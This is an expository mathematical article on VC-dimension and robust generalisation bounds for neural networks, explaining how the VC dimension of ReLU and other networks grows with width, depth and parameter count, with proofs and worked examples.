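# VC-dimension bounds on the robust generalisation of neural networks, and their dependence on width and depth

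## What do VC dimension and robust error measure?

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension (VC dimension) of a family of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found around 1970 that this number determines whether a learner can use examples to choose a classifier from the family and trust it on new data, and roughly how many examples it needs. A neural network architecture is such a family, with one classifier for every setting of the weights, so it has a VC dimension, which grows as the network becomes wider and deeper.

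Robust error counts the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, as ordinary test error does, plus those that an adversary could make it get wrong with a small change, such as a faint alteration to an image's pixels. The subject drew wide attention after 2013, when it became clear that accurate image classifiers fail on altered images that look unchanged to a person. VC bounds on robust generalisation extend the classical theory to robust error by limiting how far it can be higher on new data than on the training data.

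### One guarantee for a whole class

A classifier $h$ assigns one of two labels, $+1$ or $-1$, to each input $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers. Taking the sign of a neural network's output turns the network into a classifier. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, describe a network by a directed graph, an activation function, a weight for each edge and a bias for each node. Each neuron adds its bias to the sum of its weighted inputs and applies the activation function to the total $a$. In a ReLU network, this function is $\max(0, a)$. The graph and the activation function make up the architecture. An architecture with $P$ weights and biases yields a class $H$ of classifiers as those parameters range over all real numbers.

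Suppose that an unknown distribution produces labelled examples $(x, y)$, and that the learner sees $n$ independent ones. The training error of $h$ is the fraction of those $n$ examples that $h$ gets wrong. The test error is the probability that $h$ gets a fresh example wrong. If $h$ is fixed before the learner sees the data, then by Hoeffding's inequality the two errors differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

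Training breaks the premise, because the learner picks $h$ for doing well on this sample. A rich enough class contains a classifier that is right on all $n$ training points and wrong nearly everywhere else, and its training error of zero doesn't distinguish it from a good classifier. The usual remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that holds for every member of the class at once and so covers whichever one the learner picks.

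For a finite class of $N$ classifiers, the $N$ failure probabilities add up to at most $2Ne^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, so $n \geq \log(2N/\eta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ examples keep every gap within $\varepsilon$, except with probability at most $\eta$. For a million classifiers, a gap of 0.05 and a failure probability of 1%, about 3,800 examples are enough. But the weights of a network are real numbers, so $N$ is infinite and the sum gives no useful bound.

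### Shattering and the growth function

Although $H$ contains infinitely many classifiers, any two that agree on a sample of $m$ points make the same mistakes there, so we can count distinct labellings instead of classifiers. The growth function $\Pi_H(m)$ is the largest number of labellings that $H$ can produce on any $m$ points, and it is at most $2^m$. If $H$ produces all $2^m$ labellings of some set of $m$ points, it shatters that set. The VC dimension $v$ is the size of the largest set that $H$ shatters, or infinite if $H$ shatters sets of every size.

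Half-planes show how the definition works. A half-plane classifier labels a point of the plane by the sign of $f(x) = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + b$. Take the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and choose any labels $y_0, y_1, y_2$ for them. The function

$$f(x) = y_0 + (y_1 - y_0)\,x_1 + (y_2 - y_0)\,x_2$$

equals $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ at the three points, so its sign is right at each of them. All eight labellings are available, and $v \geq 3$. (Three points on a line would not do, since no half-plane separates the middle one from the outer two. That is no objection: the definition asks for one shattered set of each size, not for all of them.)

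To show $v < 4$, we must find, for any four points $p_1, \dots, p_4$, a labelling that no half-plane produces. The conditions $\sum c_i p_i = 0$ and $\sum c_i = 0$ are three linear equations in the four unknowns $c_i$, so they have a solution in which the $c_i$ are not all zero. We scale it so that the positive $c_i$ sum to 1 and the negative ones sum to $-1$. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the first equation gives a point $q$ that is a weighted average both of the points with positive $c_i$ and of the points with negative $c_i$. We label the first group $+1$ and the second $-1$. Because $f$ is linear apart from its constant, $f(q)$ is the same weighted average of the values of $f$ in each group. If $f$ got all these labels right, $f(q)$ would be both positive and negative, which is impossible. So no half-plane produces this labelling, and $v = 3$. The same argument in $d$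 dimensions gives $d + 1$.

The VC dimension equals the number of parameters here, but not in general. For example, the classifiers $\operatorname{sign}(\sin \theta x)$ on the line have one parameter, $\theta$, and infinite VC dimension. A bound for neural networks must therefore take into account the activation function as well as the number of weights.

Sauer's lemma is what makes the VC dimension useful. If $H$ has VC dimension $v$, then

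$$\Pi_H(m) \;\leq\; \sum_{i=0}^{v} \binom{m}{i} \;\leq\; \left(\frac{em}{v}\right)^{v},$$

with the last inequality valid once $m \geq v$. Growth is exponential up to $v$ points and only polynomial afterwards. On four points the lemma allows half-planes 15 labellings out of 16, and they actually reach 14. On 100 points it allows 166,751, against $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The proof establishes something slightly stronger, by induction on the number of points: a class never produces more labellings of a set than it shatters subsets of that set. It shatters no subset with more than $v$ points, and counting the smaller subsets gives the sum.

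To get a guarantee from here, we imagine a second sample of $n$ examples. If some member of $H$ has a large gap between training and test error, it probably also makes noticeably different numbers of mistakes on the real and imaginary samples. Comparing the two samples involves only $2n$ points, so the argument for finite classes applies with $\Pi_H(2n)$ in place of $N$. Since $\log \Pi_H(2n) \leq v\log(2en/v)$, the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{(v\log(n/v) + \log(1/\eta))/n}$ when $n$ is well above $v$. A finer argument removes the factor $\log(n/v)$.

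### How many examples

Learning theorists state the result as a sample size. In their framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best test error in the class, except with probability $\eta$. With no assumption about how well the best member does, the required number of examples is of order

$$\frac{v + \log(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

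and the learner can simply choose the member with the lowest training error, which is empirical risk minimisation. When some member makes no error at all, the order drops to

$$\frac{v + \log(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of 100, because a classifier with test error above $\varepsilon$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \leq e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The exponent contains $\varepsilon$, where Hoeffding's inequality has $\varepsilon^2$.

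Both orders are also lower bounds, up to constants. On a set that $H$ shatters, the labels of the sampled points don't help predict the labels of the others, so a learner who has seen only half the set can only guess the rest. This is why distribution-free learning is impossible when the VC dimension is infinite.

In the zero-error case, the standard analysis of a consistent classifier (one that fits every training example) gives a sample size of order $(v\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\eta))/\varepsilon$, and for some consistent classifiers the factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is unavoidable. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it by taking a majority vote over classifiers trained on a recursive family of subsamples. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, show that three classifiers are enough. They split the sample into three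 blocks, train one consistent classifier on each and take the majority vote. The vote is wrong at a point only if at least two of the classifiers are wrong there, so its test error is at most the total probability of the three pairwise overlaps between their error sets. They prove that each overlap has probability of order $(v + \log(1/\eta))/n$.

Their theorem has a constant of $10^7$, so taken literally it guarantees nothing until the sample exceeds ten million times $v$. They made little effort to keep the constant small in the proof. Still, a bound stated as "of order" can leave out a large constant, so a sample-size theorem is better evidence about how the requirement scales than about how many examples a particular network needs.

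A proper learner must output a member of $H$, while an improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote of several members. A majority vote of three half-planes, for example, is usually not a half-plane. In ordinary classification, the choice between proper and improper learning changes the required sample size by at most a logarithmic factor.

The pseudodimension, which appears often in work on networks, extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions, such as a network's output before taking the sign. It is the largest $m$ for which there are points $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and thresholds $t_1, \dots, t_m$ such that, for every subset of the points, some function in the class exceeds $t_i$ at $x_i$ exactly when $x_i$ is in the subset. It is never smaller than the VC dimension of the functions' signs. Bartlett and colleagues note that the two are equal for a fixed network architecture,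 so an upper bound on either applies to both.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit pure noise on the sample at hand. Flip a fair coin $\sigma_i = \pm 1$ for each example, find the member that correlates best with the flips, and average over the coins:

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i).$$

For $\pm1$-valued classifiers this is at most $\sqrt{2\log \Pi_H(n)/n}$, and hence at most $\sqrt{2v\log(en/v)/n}$ for $n \geq v$. It can be far smaller than these bounds because it depends on the actual inputs and, for real-valued functions, on the size of the weights, whereas $v$ is determined by the worst-case arrangement of points.

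### Robust error

The adversary enters through a perturbation set, the set of altered versions of $x$ that the classifier may have to face. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, allows any non-empty set for each $x$, but the usual choice is a ball of radius $r$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, the ball is

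$$B_r(x) = \{z : |z_i - x_i| \leq r \text{ for every coordinate } i\}.$$

For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary change the brightness of all 784 pixels at once, each independently up or down by at most 0.1. Although each pixel changes little, the altered image can be as far as 2.8 from the original in Euclidean distance.

The robust error of $h$ is the probability that the adversary can win on a random example:

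$$R_r(h) = \Pr\big[\text{there is } z \in B_r(x) \text{ with } h(z) \neq y\big].$$

When $r = 0$, $R_r(h)$ is the test error. The robust training error is the share of the $n$ training examples that $h$ misclassifies under some perturbation of size at most $r$, and the robust generalisation gap is $R_r(h)$ minus the robust training error. Robust empirical risk minimisation picks a member of $H$ with the lowest robust training error.

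Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, treat this rule as the formal version of adversarial training, the most successful defence in practice. Adversarial training searches for a damaging change to each training input, then adjusts the weights to fit the altered inputs. It matches the rule only loosely, because the search can miss the worst change in the ball and the adjustment may not reach the best weights. Hanneke and Shaeiri point out that stronger attacks later broke many heuristic defences. An attack can miss a damaging change that exists, so measuring robust error by attack can underestimate it on both the training set and the test set.

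### Separation, margins and the Lipschitz property

Requiring robustness also limits which labellings are possible. Suppose two points lie on a line, at 0.30 with label $-1$ and at 0.45 with label $+1$. With $r = 0.1$, their perturbation sets are the intervals $[0.20, 0.40]$ and $[0.35, 0.55]$, which overlap. A classifier gives the point 0.37 only one label, so an adversary can cause an error on one of the two examples by moving it there. If the second point were at 0.55 instead, the intervals would not overlap, and a threshold between 0.40 and 0.45 would classify both examples robustly.

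In general, two points with different labels must lie more than $2r$ apart, since otherwise their midpoint belongs to both perturbation sets. This holds for balls in any norm and for any class $H$, so a wider or deeper network cannot avoid it. On the unit interval with $r = 0.1$, this requirement alone keeps the learning problem small, because at most five points can be pairwise more than 0.2 apart. For the 784-pixel images, the corresponding limit in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is $5^{784}$, so separation alone gives no useful bound on the number of examples.

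A function $g$ is 1-Lipschitz in a norm when its output changes by no more than its input does, $|g(x) - g(z)| \leq \|x - z\|$. Whether a function is 1-Lipschitz depends on the norm. The sum of all 784 pixel values is 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute coordinate changes. It is not 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because raising every pixel by 0.1 is an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.1 but raises the sum by 78.4.

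For a classifier given by the sign of $g$, the margin on an example is $y\,g(x)$: positive when the classification is correct, and larger when $g(x)$ is further from the decision boundary at zero. On its own a margin means little, since multiplying $g$ by 1,000 multiplies every margin by 1,000 and leaves the classifier as it was. The Lipschitz property fixes the scale. If $g$ is 1-Lipschitz and $y\,g(x) > r$, then every $z$ in $B_r(x)$ satisfies

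$$y\,g(z) \;\geq\; y\,g(x) - r \;>\; 0,$$

and the adversary cannot win on that example. The separation requirement reappears here too: for $g$ to exceed $r$ at one point and lie below $-r$ at another, it must change by more than $2r$, so the points must be more than $2r$ apart.

VC dimension can now be used to bound robust error in two ways. The margin-based approach applies to 1-Lipschitz networks and gives a simpler upper bound, $R_r(h) \leq \Pr[\,y\,g(x) \leq r\,]$. The right-hand side depends only on the value of $g$ at unaltered inputs, and the pseudodimension of the class controls how far this probability can exceed the fraction of training examples with margin at most $r$. However, the architecture or the training has to enforce the Lipschitz condition, and the bound is somewhat pessimistic because an example with a margin below $r$ may still be classified correctly under every allowed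 perturbation.

The approach based on the robust loss leaves the network unchanged and changes what counts as an error. Each classifier $h$ defines a function that equals 1 on $(x, y)$ when the adversary can make $h$ err there and 0 otherwise. These functions form the robust loss class, whose VC dimension is called the adversarial VC dimension. Substituting this dimension for $v$ in the $1/\varepsilon^2$ formula gives, as Montasser sets out, a number of examples that keeps robust training error within $\varepsilon$ of robust error for every member of $H$ at once. This requires no Lipschitz condition. However, bounds in terms of width and depth are bounds on $v$, and a small $v$ does not by itself make the adversarial VC dimension small.

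## How does the VC dimension of a ReLU network grow with width and depth?

The VC dimension $v$ of a ReLU network is roughly the number of parameters times the number of layers, times a logarithm. More precisely, let $v(P, L)$ be the largest VC dimension of any ReLU architecture with $P$ weights and biases and $L$ layers. Bartlett and colleagues prove that there are constants $c$ and $C$ with

$$c\,PL\log(P/L) \;\leq\; v(P,L) \;\leq\; C\,PL\log P.$$

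The upper and lower bounds have the same order when $L$ is below, say, $P^{0.99}$, which covers any network in practical use. They also prove that $v$ is at most of order $PU$, where $U$ is the number of non-linear neurons, and that some architectures reach that order. Before their work, the best upper bounds were of order $P^2$ and $PL\log P + PL^2$, and the best lower bounds were of order $PL$ and $P \log P$.

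The upper bound holds for every architecture with $P$ parameters and $L$ layers, but the lower bound only shows that some such architecture has a VC dimension that large. Others have a smaller one. For example, a network with a single input and one hidden layer of $w$ ReLU neurons has $3w + 1$ parameters and a VC dimension of exactly $w + 1$, with no logarithmic factor, according to *Neural Network Approximation* (2020).

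### From parameters to width and depth

A fully connected network with $L$ layers of $w$ neurons has about $w^2$ weights between each pair of neighbouring layers, so $P$ is about $Lw^2$ and $U$ is about $Lw$. (This assumes that the input dimension $d$ is not much larger than $w$. Otherwise the $dw$ weights of the first layer need a separate count.) Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth*, substitute these values into both upper bounds and get

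$$v \;\leq\; \min\big\{\,C_1\,w^2L^2\log(wL),\;\; C_2\,w^3L^2\,\big\}.$$

The second expression, which comes from $PU$, is smaller only when $w$ is below about $\log(wL)$, which happens only in very narrow and very deep networks. At constant width it gives $L^2$, without the logarithmic factor. At constant depth the first expression gives $w^2\log w$.

These bounds apply to one architecture at a time, but theorists often want a bound for the class of all networks up to a given width $w$ and depth. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) shows that a single architecture of width $2w$ contains this whole class, so the bounds extend to it with only a change in the constant.

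$v$ grows quadratically with depth if we fix the width, and linearly if we fix the number of parameters. When we add layers of the same width, $P$ grows in proportion to $L$, so $PL$ grows as $L^2$. When we add layers but keep $P$ fixed, the layers must become narrower, with $w = \sqrt{P/L}$, and $PL$ grows only as $L$. The following figures leave out the constants and use natural logarithms.

| Network | $L$ | $w$ | $P \approx Lw^2$ | $PL \log P$ |
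|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 4 | 500 | 1 million | 55 million |
| Deep, same parameter count | 100 | 100 | 1 million | 1.4 billion |
| Deep, same width | 100 | 500 | 25 million | 43 billion |

Without the constants, only ratios between the bounds are meaningful. Making the network 25 times deeper at the same parameter count raises the bound by a factor of 25, and also raises the number of examples the VC guarantee requires. If the width is kept the same instead, the bound rises by a factor of about 770, which is $25^2 = 625$ multiplied by the small factor by which the logarithm grows.

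Networks can also be compared at a constant number of neurons $U$. The shape of a fully connected network then hardly affects the bound, because $L^2w^2 = U^2$. For example, a network of 100 layers with 20 neurons each has 2,000 neurons, the same number as the shallow network in the table. Its bound is similar (42 million instead of 55 million), although it has only 40,000 parameters.

### Counting regions of parameter space

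To prove the upper bound, Bartlett and colleagues fix $m$ inputs and ask how many labellings of them the network can produce as its parameters vary. A setting of the parameters is a point in $P$-dimensional space. If the network's output on each input were a polynomial in the parameters, an old result of Hugh Warren's would finish the job. Given $s$ polynomials of degree at most $D$ in $q \leq s$ variables, record for each point which of them are positive there. Warren's lemma, in the form they use, limits the number of different records, or sign patterns, to

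$$2\left(\frac{2esD}{q}\right)^{q}.$$

In the lemma's bound, the number of polynomials appears only in the base, and the exponent is the number of variables. For example, 100 linear functions of two variables have $2^{100}$ conceivable sign patterns, but the lemma limits the number that can occur to about 148,000. The zero sets of these functions are 100 lines, which divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions.

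A ReLU network's output is a piecewise polynomial in its parameters, because each neuron returns either zero or its net input (the weighted sum plus the bias). If we fix which neurons are on for each of the $m$ inputs, the output on each input is a polynomial. So the proof divides parameter space, one layer at a time, into regions where this activation pattern stays the same.

The first layer has $k_1$ neurons, so its net inputs are $k_1 m$ linear functions of the parameters, one for each pair of neuron and input. Warren's lemma bounds the number of regions of parameter space on which all their signs are constant. Within one region, each first-layer neuron returns either zero or a known linear function of the parameters on each of the $m$ inputs.

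The net inputs of the second layer multiply its weights by those first-layer outputs, so within a region they are polynomials of degree 2 in the parameters of both layers. Their signs cut every existing region into smaller ones, and the lemma again limits how many. In layer $i$ the polynomials have degree $i$ and involve all parameters up to that layer. Let $P_i$ be the number of parameters in layers 1 to $i$, and $k_i$ the number of neurons in layer $i$. After the last layer, whose sign is the label itself, the product of all the limits is

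$$\Pi_H(m) \;\leq\; \prod_{i=1}^{L} 2\left(\frac{2e\,m\,k_i\,i}{P_i}\right)^{P_i}.$$

If the network shatters the $m$ inputs, the left side is $2^m$. Taking logarithms leaves $m$ on one side and, on the other, $L$ plus $\sum P_i$ times a logarithm that contains $m$. Solving for $m$ gives

$$v \;\leq\; L + \Big(\sum_{i=1}^L P_i\Big)\log_2\!\big(4eR\log_2(2eR)\big), \qquad R = \sum_{i=1}^L i\,k_i.$$

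Since $R$ is at most $U^2$, the logarithm is of order $\log U$. Each $P_i$ is at most $P$, so the sum is at most $PL$, and the bound $PL\log P$ follows.

### Effective depth

The factor $L$ enters because the proof counts the same parameters repeatedly. A first-layer weight influences the net inputs of every later layer, so it appears in all of $P_1, \dots, P_L$, whereas a weight in the last layer appears only in $P_L$. Bartlett and colleagues define the effective depth as the average number of appearances per parameter,

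$$\bar L = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{L} P_i,$$

and their bound is really of order $\bar L P \log U$.

In a ten-layer network with the same number of parameters in each layer, $\bar L = 5.5$. If 90% of the parameters are in the first layer and the rest are spread evenly over the others, $\bar L$ is 9.5. If the 90% are in the last layer instead, it is 1.5. So two networks with the same depth and parameter count can have upper bounds that differ by a factor of about six, though the bound could simply be loose for networks with most of their parameters near the output. The evidence that parameters near the input do contribute more to the VC dimension is that the networks known to reach the order $PL\log(P/L)$ have nearly all their parameters there.

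The bound $PU$ needs a different argument, which applies to one input at a time. If the neurons are ordered so that each comes after those that feed it, whether the first is on depends on one polynomial inequality in the weights and the input. The inequality for each later neuron depends on which earlier neurons are on. The label is therefore a logical combination of inequalities whose number grows exponentially with $U$. For a ReLU network there are fewer than $2 \cdot 3^U$, each of degree at most $U+1$. By a theorem of Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum, a class with $P$ parameters whose labels depend on $s$ polynomial inequalities of degree at most $D$ has VC dimension at most $2P\log_2(8eDs)$. With $s = 2 \cdot 3^U$ and $D = U+1$, the logarithm is of order $U$, so the bound is of order $PU$.

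### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

Proving the lower bound requires constructing a network that shatters many points. The construction uses bit extraction, in which a weight stores a string of labels as its binary digits and later layers read out the digit corresponding to the input.

Take a network with five inputs. The first two choose one of two weights and the other three choose one of three digits. A point has a 1 in one of the first two coordinates, a 1 in one of the last three, and zeros elsewhere, so there are six points. Write the labels as 0 and 1, and suppose we want 1, 0, 1 on the three points that choose the first weight and 0, 1, 1 on the three that choose the second. We set

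$$a_1 = 0.101_2 = \tfrac58, \qquad a_2 = 0.011_2 = \tfrac38.$$

The first layer computes $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$, which equals whichever weight the input chooses. Call this value $a$. The next step uses two ReLU neurons:

$$b(a) = \max(0,\,8a-3) - \max(0,\,8a-4).$$

This function is 0 when $a \leq 3/8$ and 1 when $a \geq 1/2$. No multiple of $1/8$ lies in between, so $b(a)$ is the first binary digit of $a$. Replacing $a$ by $2a - b(a)$ deletes that digit and moves the others up by one place. For $a = 5/8$, the first digit is 1 and the remainder is $1/4$. The second digit is 0 and the remainder is $1/2$, so the last digit is 1. The same layers produce 0, 1, 1 from $3/8$.

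With all three digits $b_1, b_2, b_3$ available, the network outputs

$$\sum_{t=1}^{3}\max(0,\; x_{2+t} + b_t - 1).$$

The term for the chosen digit equals that digit, and the other two terms are zero. Each of $a_1$ and $a_2$ can be any of the eight multiples of $1/8$ from 0 to $7/8$, which gives 64 pairs, one for each of the $2^6$ labellings of the six points. The rest of the network can stay fixed, so two adjustable weights are enough to shatter six points.

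$q$ weights with $k$ digits each shatter $qk$ points. Most of the $P$ parameters can serve as storage, so $q$ can be of order $P$. If each digit takes a constant number of layers to read, $k$ is of order $L$, which gives the older lower bound of order $PL$. Bartlett and colleagues improve this by a logarithmic factor by reading $t$ digits at once. The first $t$ digits of $a$ determine which of $2^t$ equal intervals contains it, and a block of five layers can test all the intervals in parallel, using about $(11+t)2^t$ parameters. With $t = \tfrac12\log_2(P/L)$, the blocks use only a small share of $P$, and the number of readable digits rises to order $L\log(P/L)$.

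Their parameter counts include constants, so we can calculate how many points the construction shatters. With a million parameters and 8 layers, it reads 12 digits in one block and shatters about 10.9 million points. With the same number of parameters and 98 layers, it reads 152 digits in 19 blocks of eight and shatters about 138 million. About 12 times as many layers give about 13 times as many points, as the linear law predicts.

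These networks are unusual, though. The deeper one has about 907,000 inputs, and its storage weights need 152 binary digits each, while a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Real computers store weights with finite precision, which limits how much the VC dimension can grow with depth when the parameter count is constant. If every weight has 32 bits, a network with $P$ parameters has at most $2^{32P}$ parameter settings, and it needs at least $2^v$ of them to shatter $v$ points, so $v \leq 32P$ at any depth. For a million parameters, this limit is 32 million, well below the 138 million that the construction reaches with exact real weights.

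Even with exact weights, bit extraction cannot improve on $PL\log(P/L)$ by more than a constant factor. To read the last digit of a $k$-digit binary number, a network must distinguish odd from even integers between 0 and $2^k - 1$, so its output must cross $1/2$ at least $2^k - 1$ times. As a function of one input, a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and each piece crosses $1/2$ at most once. Bartlett and colleagues show that the network has at most $(24P/L)^L$ pieces, so $k$ is at most of order $L\log(P/L)$.

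### Fully connected networks

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* that the bit-extraction bounds rely on carefully designed sparse architectures. Those bounds do not establish that ordinary fully connected networks also have a VC dimension near $L^2w^2$, but this can be proved using approximation theory. Shen and colleagues construct ReLU networks, with width proportional to $w$ and depth proportional to $L$, that approximate every function on the interval $[0,1]$ with slope at most 1 to within an error of order $1/(w^2L^2\log w)$.

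We divide the interval into $K$ equal parts and place a triangular bump on each, pointing either up or down. With slopes of at most 1, the bumps can have height of order $1/K$. There are $2^K$ such functions, one for every choice of directions. A network that approximates one of them with an error smaller than the height of the bumps has the same sign as that function at all $K$ peaks. So the class of networks shatters the $K$ peaks, and we can take $K$ as large as order $w^2L^2\log w$. If a network has more than one input, we can set the weights on all but one to zero, so the conclusion doesn't depend on $d$.

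In this one-dimensional case, the explicit version of the approximation theorem applies from width 243 and depth 31. The lower bound has a factor of $\log w$ where the upper bound has $\log(wL)$, but these are of the same order unless the network is enormously deeper than it is wide. The VC dimension of fully connected ReLU networks therefore grows as $L^2w^2$, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Other activation functions

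For networks of threshold neurons, which output 1 if their net input is positive and 0 otherwise, the VC dimension $v$ has an upper bound that depends on the total number of parameters $P$ but not separately on depth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a short proof. A neuron with $q$ incoming weights and a bias is a half-space classifier, whose VC dimension, $q+1$, equals its number of parameters. By Sauer's lemma, it can label $m$ points in at most $(em)^{q+1}$ ways once its inputs from the earlier layers are fixed. Multiplying over all neurons gives at most $(em)^P$ labellings. Shattering $m$ points requires $2^m$ labellings, so $v$ is at most of order $P\log P$. Each parameter contributes only one factor of $em$ because the earlier layers output only zeros and ones, which stay the same within a region of parameter space whatever the exact weights.

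For a fully connected threshold network with few inputs, the VC dimension can be much smaller still. Along any straight line through input space, the first layer's $w$ neurons switch at no more than $w$ points. Later layers receive the same signals everywhere between consecutive switches, so they can't divide the line any further. By the same reasoning, the VC dimension with $d$ inputs is at most of order $w^d$ at any depth.

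Kong and colleagues then add neurons that simply pass on their net input, without a threshold, and watch the depth factor return. With $s$ such linear neurons per layer, $1 \leq s \leq w$, the VC dimension is of order

$$\max\{L^2ws,\; Lw^2\},$$

up to a logarithm. For 100 layers of width 100, one linear neuron per layer leaves this at a million, which is about the number of parameters. With 100 of them per layer it is 100 million, the same as for a ReLU network of that shape. This is good evidence about where the extra factor of depth comes from: a ReLU network can carry real numbers forward through its layers, with many digits in each, and a plain threshold network can carry only bits.

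| Activation | Upper bound on $v$ (order) | Lower bound for some architectures (order) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $P\log P$ | $P\log P$ |
| ReLU, other piecewise linear | $PL\log P$, also $PU$ | $PL\log(P/L)$, also $PU$ |
| Piecewise polynomial, degree 2 or more | $PL^2 + PL\log P$, also $PU$ | $PL\log(P/L)$ |
| Sigmoid | $P^2U^2$ | $PL\log(P/L)$ |
| Sine | infinite | infinite |

For a piecewise-polynomial activation such as $\max(0,a)^2$, the region-counting proof still works, but the degree of the polynomials roughly doubles with each layer. The logarithm of the degree therefore adds another factor of $L$, which gives the term $PL^2$. Nobody knows whether the VC dimension of such networks can exceed the ReLU order, and Bartlett and colleagues note that closing the gap will require a technique other than bit extraction. Recent work on powers of ReLU, such as *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*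 (2026), still uses the older bounds $P^2$ and $L^2P\log P$.

The sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped curve, so it has no pieces to count. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) lists $P^2U^2$ as the general upper bound. The lower bound in the table holds because bit extraction can be done with only threshold and linear neurons. On a finite set of points, a sigmoid neuron can imitate a threshold neuron arbitrarily closely with very large weights, or a linear neuron with very small weights. The upper and lower bounds for sigmoid networks are far apart.

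*Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample* (2026) proves that the VC dimension is finite for a broad class of activations, those definable in an o-minimal structure. In such a structure, every definable subset of the line is a finite union of points and intervals. ReLU and the sigmoid qualify, but the sine function on the whole line doesn't, because it is positive on infinitely many separate intervals.

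### Work from 2026

The ReLU bound itself has not changed. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026), for example, calls it sharp and uses it in the form $L^2w^2\log(Lw)$ to bound the error of learning a real-valued function from $n$ noisy examples. For networks with limited weight norms, this gives an upper bound of order $L^2w^2/n$, up to a logarithmic factor, while the paper's lower bound is $Lw^2/n$. It is an open question whether the extra factor of $L$ in the upper bound is necessary in that setting.

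Progress has come on two related questions. One is what a network can do with points that it doesn't get to choose. The constructions above place the shattered points conveniently, as the definition of the VC dimension allows. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, ask for a network size that works for every set of $m$ points in the unit ball, given that any two are at least $\delta$ apart. With two labels and a constant input dimension, they show that it is enough to have

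$$w^2L^2\log w \;\;\text{of order}\;\; m\log(1/\delta).$$

The network projects the points onto a line and stores their positions and labels in the digits of its weights. Given an input, it decodes these digits until it finds the matching position. If $1/\delta$ grows only polynomially with $m$, the required $w^2L^2$ is of order $m$, up to logarithmic factors, and depth helps as much as the VC dimension suggests. If points can be exponentially close together, with $\log(1/\delta)$ of order $m$ or more, $w^2L$ must instead be of order $m$. The network then needs about as many parameters as there are points, and making it deeper at the same parameter count no longer helps.

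Bit extraction relies on weights that can be arbitrarily large, because it needs steep ramps to separate neighbouring numbers. The construction by Bartlett and colleagues uses slopes of $2^{k+2}$ to read $k$ digits. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) studies networks with bounded weights and measures a class by its covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this number grows as $\varepsilon^{-(P-U)}$, where $U$ counts the hidden neurons. $U$ is subtracted because ReLU networks have a redundancy: doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. No factor of $L$ multiplies $P$ in this exponent, although depth can still affect the constant in front.

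## How is another architecture's VC dimension bounded by comparing it with a larger ReLU network?

The ReLU bound applies to networks in which each neuron passes one weighted sum through a piecewise linear function. Some architectures designed for robustness have neurons that measure distances or sort numbers instead, so their VC dimension has to be bounded indirectly, by comparison with a ReLU network. If a ReLU architecture $B$ computes every function that an architecture $A$ computes, then $B$ can produce every labelling that $A$ can, so it shatters every set of points that $A$ shatters. The VC dimension of $A$ is therefore at most that of $B$, and any upper bound for $B$ also holds for $A$.

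$B$ has to be a single architecture, because the ReLU bound applies to one graph at a time. Its weights may depend on the weights of $A$, but its graph has to stay the same whatever those weights are. $B$ need not otherwise resemble $A$, and its weights can be as large as the construction requires, even if the weights of $A$ are bounded.

Since shattering involves only finitely many points, $B$ doesn't even have to match $A$ everywhere. For example, a ReLU network can't reproduce the jump of a threshold neuron, because its output is continuous. But if $a$ is the neuron's net input, the function

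$$\max(0,\,a/\delta) - \max(0,\,a/\delta - 1)$$

is 0 for $a \leq 0$ and 1 for $a \geq \delta$. To shatter $m$ points, a threshold network needs $2^m$ parameter settings, and on those points they produce only finitely many net inputs. If we choose $\delta$ smaller than all the positive ones, two ReLU neurons do exactly what the threshold neuron does in every case that matters. A threshold network with $P$ parameters and $L$ layers therefore has a VC dimension of order at most $PL\log P$.

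That bound is correct but looser than the direct count, which gave $P\log P$ without the factor $L$. Comparison gives a looser bound when the two architectures match less closely.

### Why an approximation is not enough

The argument fails if $B$ only approximates the functions in $A$, because a small error can flip the sign of a small output. As an extreme example, let $A$ consist of the functions $\varepsilon\sin(\theta x)$ for all real $\theta$, and let $B$ contain only the zero function. Every function in $A$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the zero function, but $A$ has infinite VC dimension for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and $B$ has VC dimension 0.

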